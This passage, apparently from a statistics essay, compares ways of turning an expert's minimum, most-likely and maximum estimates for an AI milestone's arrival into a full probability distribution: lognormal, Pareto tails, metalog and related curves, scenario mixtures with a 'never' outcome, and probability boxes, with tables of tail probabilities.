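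The lognormal's main drawback is that σ sets the width, the skew and the tail together, so a modeller can't raise the chance of a century's delay without also moving the median or the mode. The result also depends heavily on which quantile "maximum" refers to. If 42 years is the 90% quantile, the chance of a wait longer than 60 years is 3.4%, but it falls to 0.09% if 42 years is the 99% quantile, as in the Polaris team's definition.

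If 42 years is the 95% quantile, the chance of a wait longer than 100 years is about 0.08%. The *AI 2027* method treats 2 and 42 years as the ends of an 80% interval, which raises that chance to 2%.

### A Pareto tail beyond the maximum

Another option is to keep PERT for the range the expert described and attach a separate tail. Suppose the expert gives a 5% chance of a wait longer than 42 years. The modeller scales the PERT curve down to hold 95% of the probability and gives the rest a Pareto tail:

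S(x) = 0.05 × (42/x)^α, for x above 42

The median is 15.1 years, only half a year later than PERT's. The tail depends on the exponent α.

| Exponent α | Later than 60 years | Later than 100 years | Later than 200 years | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 2.1% | 1.05% | infinite |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.88% | 0.22% | 18.8 years |
| 3 | 1.7% | 0.37% | 0.05% | 17.7 years |

The expert's three numbers can't determine α. The minimum and the most likely value only shape the part of the curve before year 42. The maximum, with its 5%, fixes one point on the tail, and the formula passes through that point whatever α is. The modeller needs a second point further out. If the chance of a wait longer than 100 years is s, then

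α = ln(0.05/s)/ln(100/42)

Few experts could defend a choice between 1% and 3%, but an answer of 1% gives an exponent of 1.86 and a mean of 19 years, while 3% gives an exponent of 0.59 and an infinite mean.

Asking an expert more questions about the middle of the distribution doesn't determine its tails. Gosling (2008), in *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, imagined an expert whose beliefs follow a normal curve and who states five quantiles, from the 10% to the 90%. He allowed for errors of 2.5 percentage points in the probabilities and a twentieth of a standard deviation in the values. Almost any symmetric curve with a single peak then fitted, including the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so fat that it has no mean. The probability of a value more than five standard deviations above the centre is about 1 in 3.5 million under the normal curve, but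 about 3.5% under a Cauchy curve within Gosling's margins.

Questions about the tail itself get less reliable answers. *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) notes that people's calibration tends to worsen as the quantiles become more extreme. How a question is asked can also greatly change people's estimates of small probabilities. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025), describes a 2023 survey in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" and were given examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning.

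The modeller can instead borrow an exponent from similar events. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests doing this for failures of AI systems at work, where data are scarce. For a warehouse robot, he starts from a distribution for ordinary machinery and adds a small probability of a draw from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts choose that probability and the shape of the tail, and the modeller revises both as the robot's record grows. A timeline has no such record, because each milestone arrives only once. Flyvbjerg and colleagues' data on late software projects imply an exponent of 2.3. If AI research resembles those projects, borrowing this exponent would give a 0.7% chance of a wait longer than 100 years.

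A simple join also leaves a gap in the density, which falls to zero just before year 42 and then jumps up again. No expert is likely to think that year 41 is almost impossible but year 43 is quite plausible. A beta-rectangular body with a 5% flat layer closes the gap when the exponent is 1.

### Curves fitted directly to quantiles

Some distributions take an expert's quantiles as their parameters. The best known is the metalog, which Keelin (2016) introduced in *The Metalog Distributions*. Its formula gives the value Q(u) below which a share u of the probability lies:

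Q(u) = a₁ + a₂L + a₃(u − ½)L + a₄(u − ½) + …, with L = ln[u/(1 − u)]

Each stated quantile gives one linear equation for the coefficients, so three quantiles determine the first three coefficients exactly. Adding terms lets the curve match more quantiles.

Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin (2025), in *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, review the metalog and its alternatives. The Johnson curves pass through three quantiles, and the modeller chooses their limits. The Myerson distribution is a lognormal shifted to pass through three quantiles, and a variant uses the log-logistic, which has a fat tail. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) uses this shifted log-logistic to turn an expert's three quantiles into a full distribution.

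If the expert meant 2, 12 and 42 years as the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, all five curves in the table match those answers exactly.

| Curve | Before today | Later than 100 years | Later than 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metalog with three terms | 4.5% | 0.26% | 1 in 330,000 |
| Johnson, starting today | 0 | 0.62% | 1 in 7,000 |
| Shifted lognormal (Myerson) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| Shifted log-logistic | 3.8% | 2.1% | 0.54% |
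| Metalog fitted to logarithms | 0 | 2.0% | 0.55% |

A modeller can easily choose a tail by accident, as the two metalogs show. The metalog fitted to the years has a tail that falls exponentially. Fitting it to the logarithms of the years is the standard way to rule out negative waits, but it also produces a power-law tail, here with an exponent of about 1.85.

Perepolkin and colleagues list the curves roughly in order of tail thickness so that a modeller can check the choice of curve. After a curve is fitted to three quantiles, the interviewer asks the expert for a fourth, further into the tail. If the expert's answer is later than the curve implies, the modeller moves to the next curve on the list. The procedure is sensible, but it relies on extreme quantiles, which people judge worst.

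The metalog can also fail to fit, because for some sets of quantiles its formula goes down where it should go up and isn't a valid distribution. With three terms and 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, this happens when one outer quantile is more than about five times as far from the median as the other. The ordinary metalog therefore can't match Ord's forecast of 3, 12 and 100 years, although the logarithmic version can.

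### Scenarios and the probability of "never"

An expert may find it easier to describe different futures separately than to compress them into one range. Suppose the estimate of 2, 12 and 42 years assumes that current methods work, and the expert gives that assumption a 75% chance. There is a 15% chance of a serious obstacle, with a median wait of 60 years and 80% of the probability between 30 and 120. The other 10% is for "never". The survival probability is

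S(x) = 0.75 × S₁(x) + 0.15 × S₂(x) + 0.10

where S₁ is the PERT curve and S₂ is a lognormal for the obstacle. The median is 18 years, the chance of a wait longer than 30 years is 26%, and the chance of one longer than 100 years is 13%, including "never".

The mixture also updates sensibly if the milestone keeps failing to arrive. After 30 years without it, the probability that current methods work falls from 75% to 9% by Bayes' rule, while the probability of the obstacle rises to 52% and that of "never" to 39%. At year 42 the probability of the PERT component reaches zero, and the forecast continues with the other two.

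Asking experts separately whether the event will ever happen matters because many published dates are conditional on it happening. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Conditional on that agreement, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying those chances by 80% gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median is about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers. The remaining 20% includes arrival after 2100 as well as "never".

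In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive or feel from its own point of view. They also asked for the probability that this would never happen. The median answer was 10%, but the average was 29% because some researchers gave very high answers. Those asked about fixed years gave an average probability of 61% by 2100. That leaves roughly 10% for arrival after 2100, so on average the researchers gave "never" nearly three times as much weight as arrival after 2100. Using a heavy tail to represent both would misdescribe their views.

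The weights given to scenarios are often guesses, and an error in the weight on "never" changes the forecast for every late date.

### Probability boxes

A modeller who doesn't know the shape of the curve can report bounds instead of choosing a curve. A probability box gives the lowest and highest cumulative probability at each date that are consistent with the available information. If the wait must be between 2 and 42 years and the curve has a single peak at 12, the chance of a wait longer than x years is at most (42 − x)/30 for x between 12 and 42. The chance of a wait longer than 30 years can then be anything from 0 to 40%. The median can be anywhere from 7 to 27 years.

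If 42 years is only the 95% quantile, the chance of a wait longer than 100 years can be anything from 0 to 5%. The modeller can narrow that range by adding assumptions. For example, if the tail is a Pareto with an exponent between 1 and 3, the chance is between 0.4% and 2.1%.

Boxes can also allow for unknown dependence between inputs. Suppose each of two research problems has a 10% chance of taking more than 20 years. The chance that at least one does is 19% if they are independent. If nobody knows how they are related, it could be anywhere from 10% to 20%.

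However, the bounds are often too wide to settle a decision. A precaution might be worth taking if the chance of a century's delay is 3% but not if it is 1%, and a box that puts the chance between 0 and 5% doesn't help the planner choose. The box also gives no upper limit on the mean wait when the tail is unbounded. Bounds tend to widen with each uncertain step in a calculation, so a box for a model with dozens of inputs may rule out very little. A box is more useful for checking whether a conclusion depends on the choice of curve.

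### What unbounded curves cost

Removing the upper limit can allow impossible values. If an expert gives an 80% interval of 30% to 90% for the chance that a research project succeeds, a lognormal fitted to that interval puts about 6% of its probability above 100%. A beta distribution or a bounded Johnson curve avoids this. For waiting times, the impossible values are usually at the early end, as with the curves that put up to 4.5% of their probability before today.

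An unbounded tail can also let a few runs dominate the mean. The Pareto tail with an exponent of 1, for example, has an infinite mean. In a simulation of 10,000 runs, about 500 exceed 42 years, and the longest is typically about 30,000 years, which alone adds three years to the calculated mean. In one simulation out of 20, the longest run exceeds 400,000 years and adds more than 40 years. Adding runs makes the problem worse because the calculated mean keeps rising, typically from about 31 years with 10,000 runs to 41 with a million.

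Summarising the distribution differently is often better than choosing a different one. Perrier describes two measures that banks and insurers use for losses. Value at risk is a quantile, such as the loss that only 1% of cases exceed, and expected shortfall is the average loss in the cases beyond it. For the Pareto tail with an exponent of 1, the 99% quantile is 210 years, which a simulation can estimate reliably. The average of the longest 1% of waits is infinite, so expected shortfall has the same problem as the mean. Adamczewski suggests summarising AI forecasts by two points on the distribution, such as the dates by which the forecast event has a 20% and an 80% chance of happening, which avoids the problem if both dates exist.

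### The same three numbers under each curve

The final table compares the curves for the estimate of 2, 12 and 42 years. PERT appears twice, the second time with its upper end moved to year 71 so that 42 is the 95% quantile, as it is for the lognormal and the Pareto-tailed curve. That change raises the chance of a wait longer than 30 years from 3% to 20%, more than the lognormal gives, but the chance of a wait longer than 60 years is still only 0.08%. How the modeller reads the maximum therefore matters most for waits of about 30 years, while the shape of the curve matters more for waits of 60 years or longer.

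| Curve | How it reads 42 years | Median | Mean | Later than 30 years | Later than 60 years | Later than 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERT | Hard limit | 14.6 years | 15.3 years | 3.1% | 0 | 0 |
| PERT, extended to year 71 | 95% quantile | 18.3 years | 20.2 years | 20% | 0.08% | 0 |
| Triangular | Hard limit | 17.5 years | 18.7 years | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| Lognormal | 95% quantile | 16.5 years | 19.4 years | 14.7% | 1.1% | 0.07% |
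| PERT with a Pareto tail, exponent 1 | 95% quantile, where the tail begins | 15.1 years | infinite | 7.9% | 3.5% | 2.1% |
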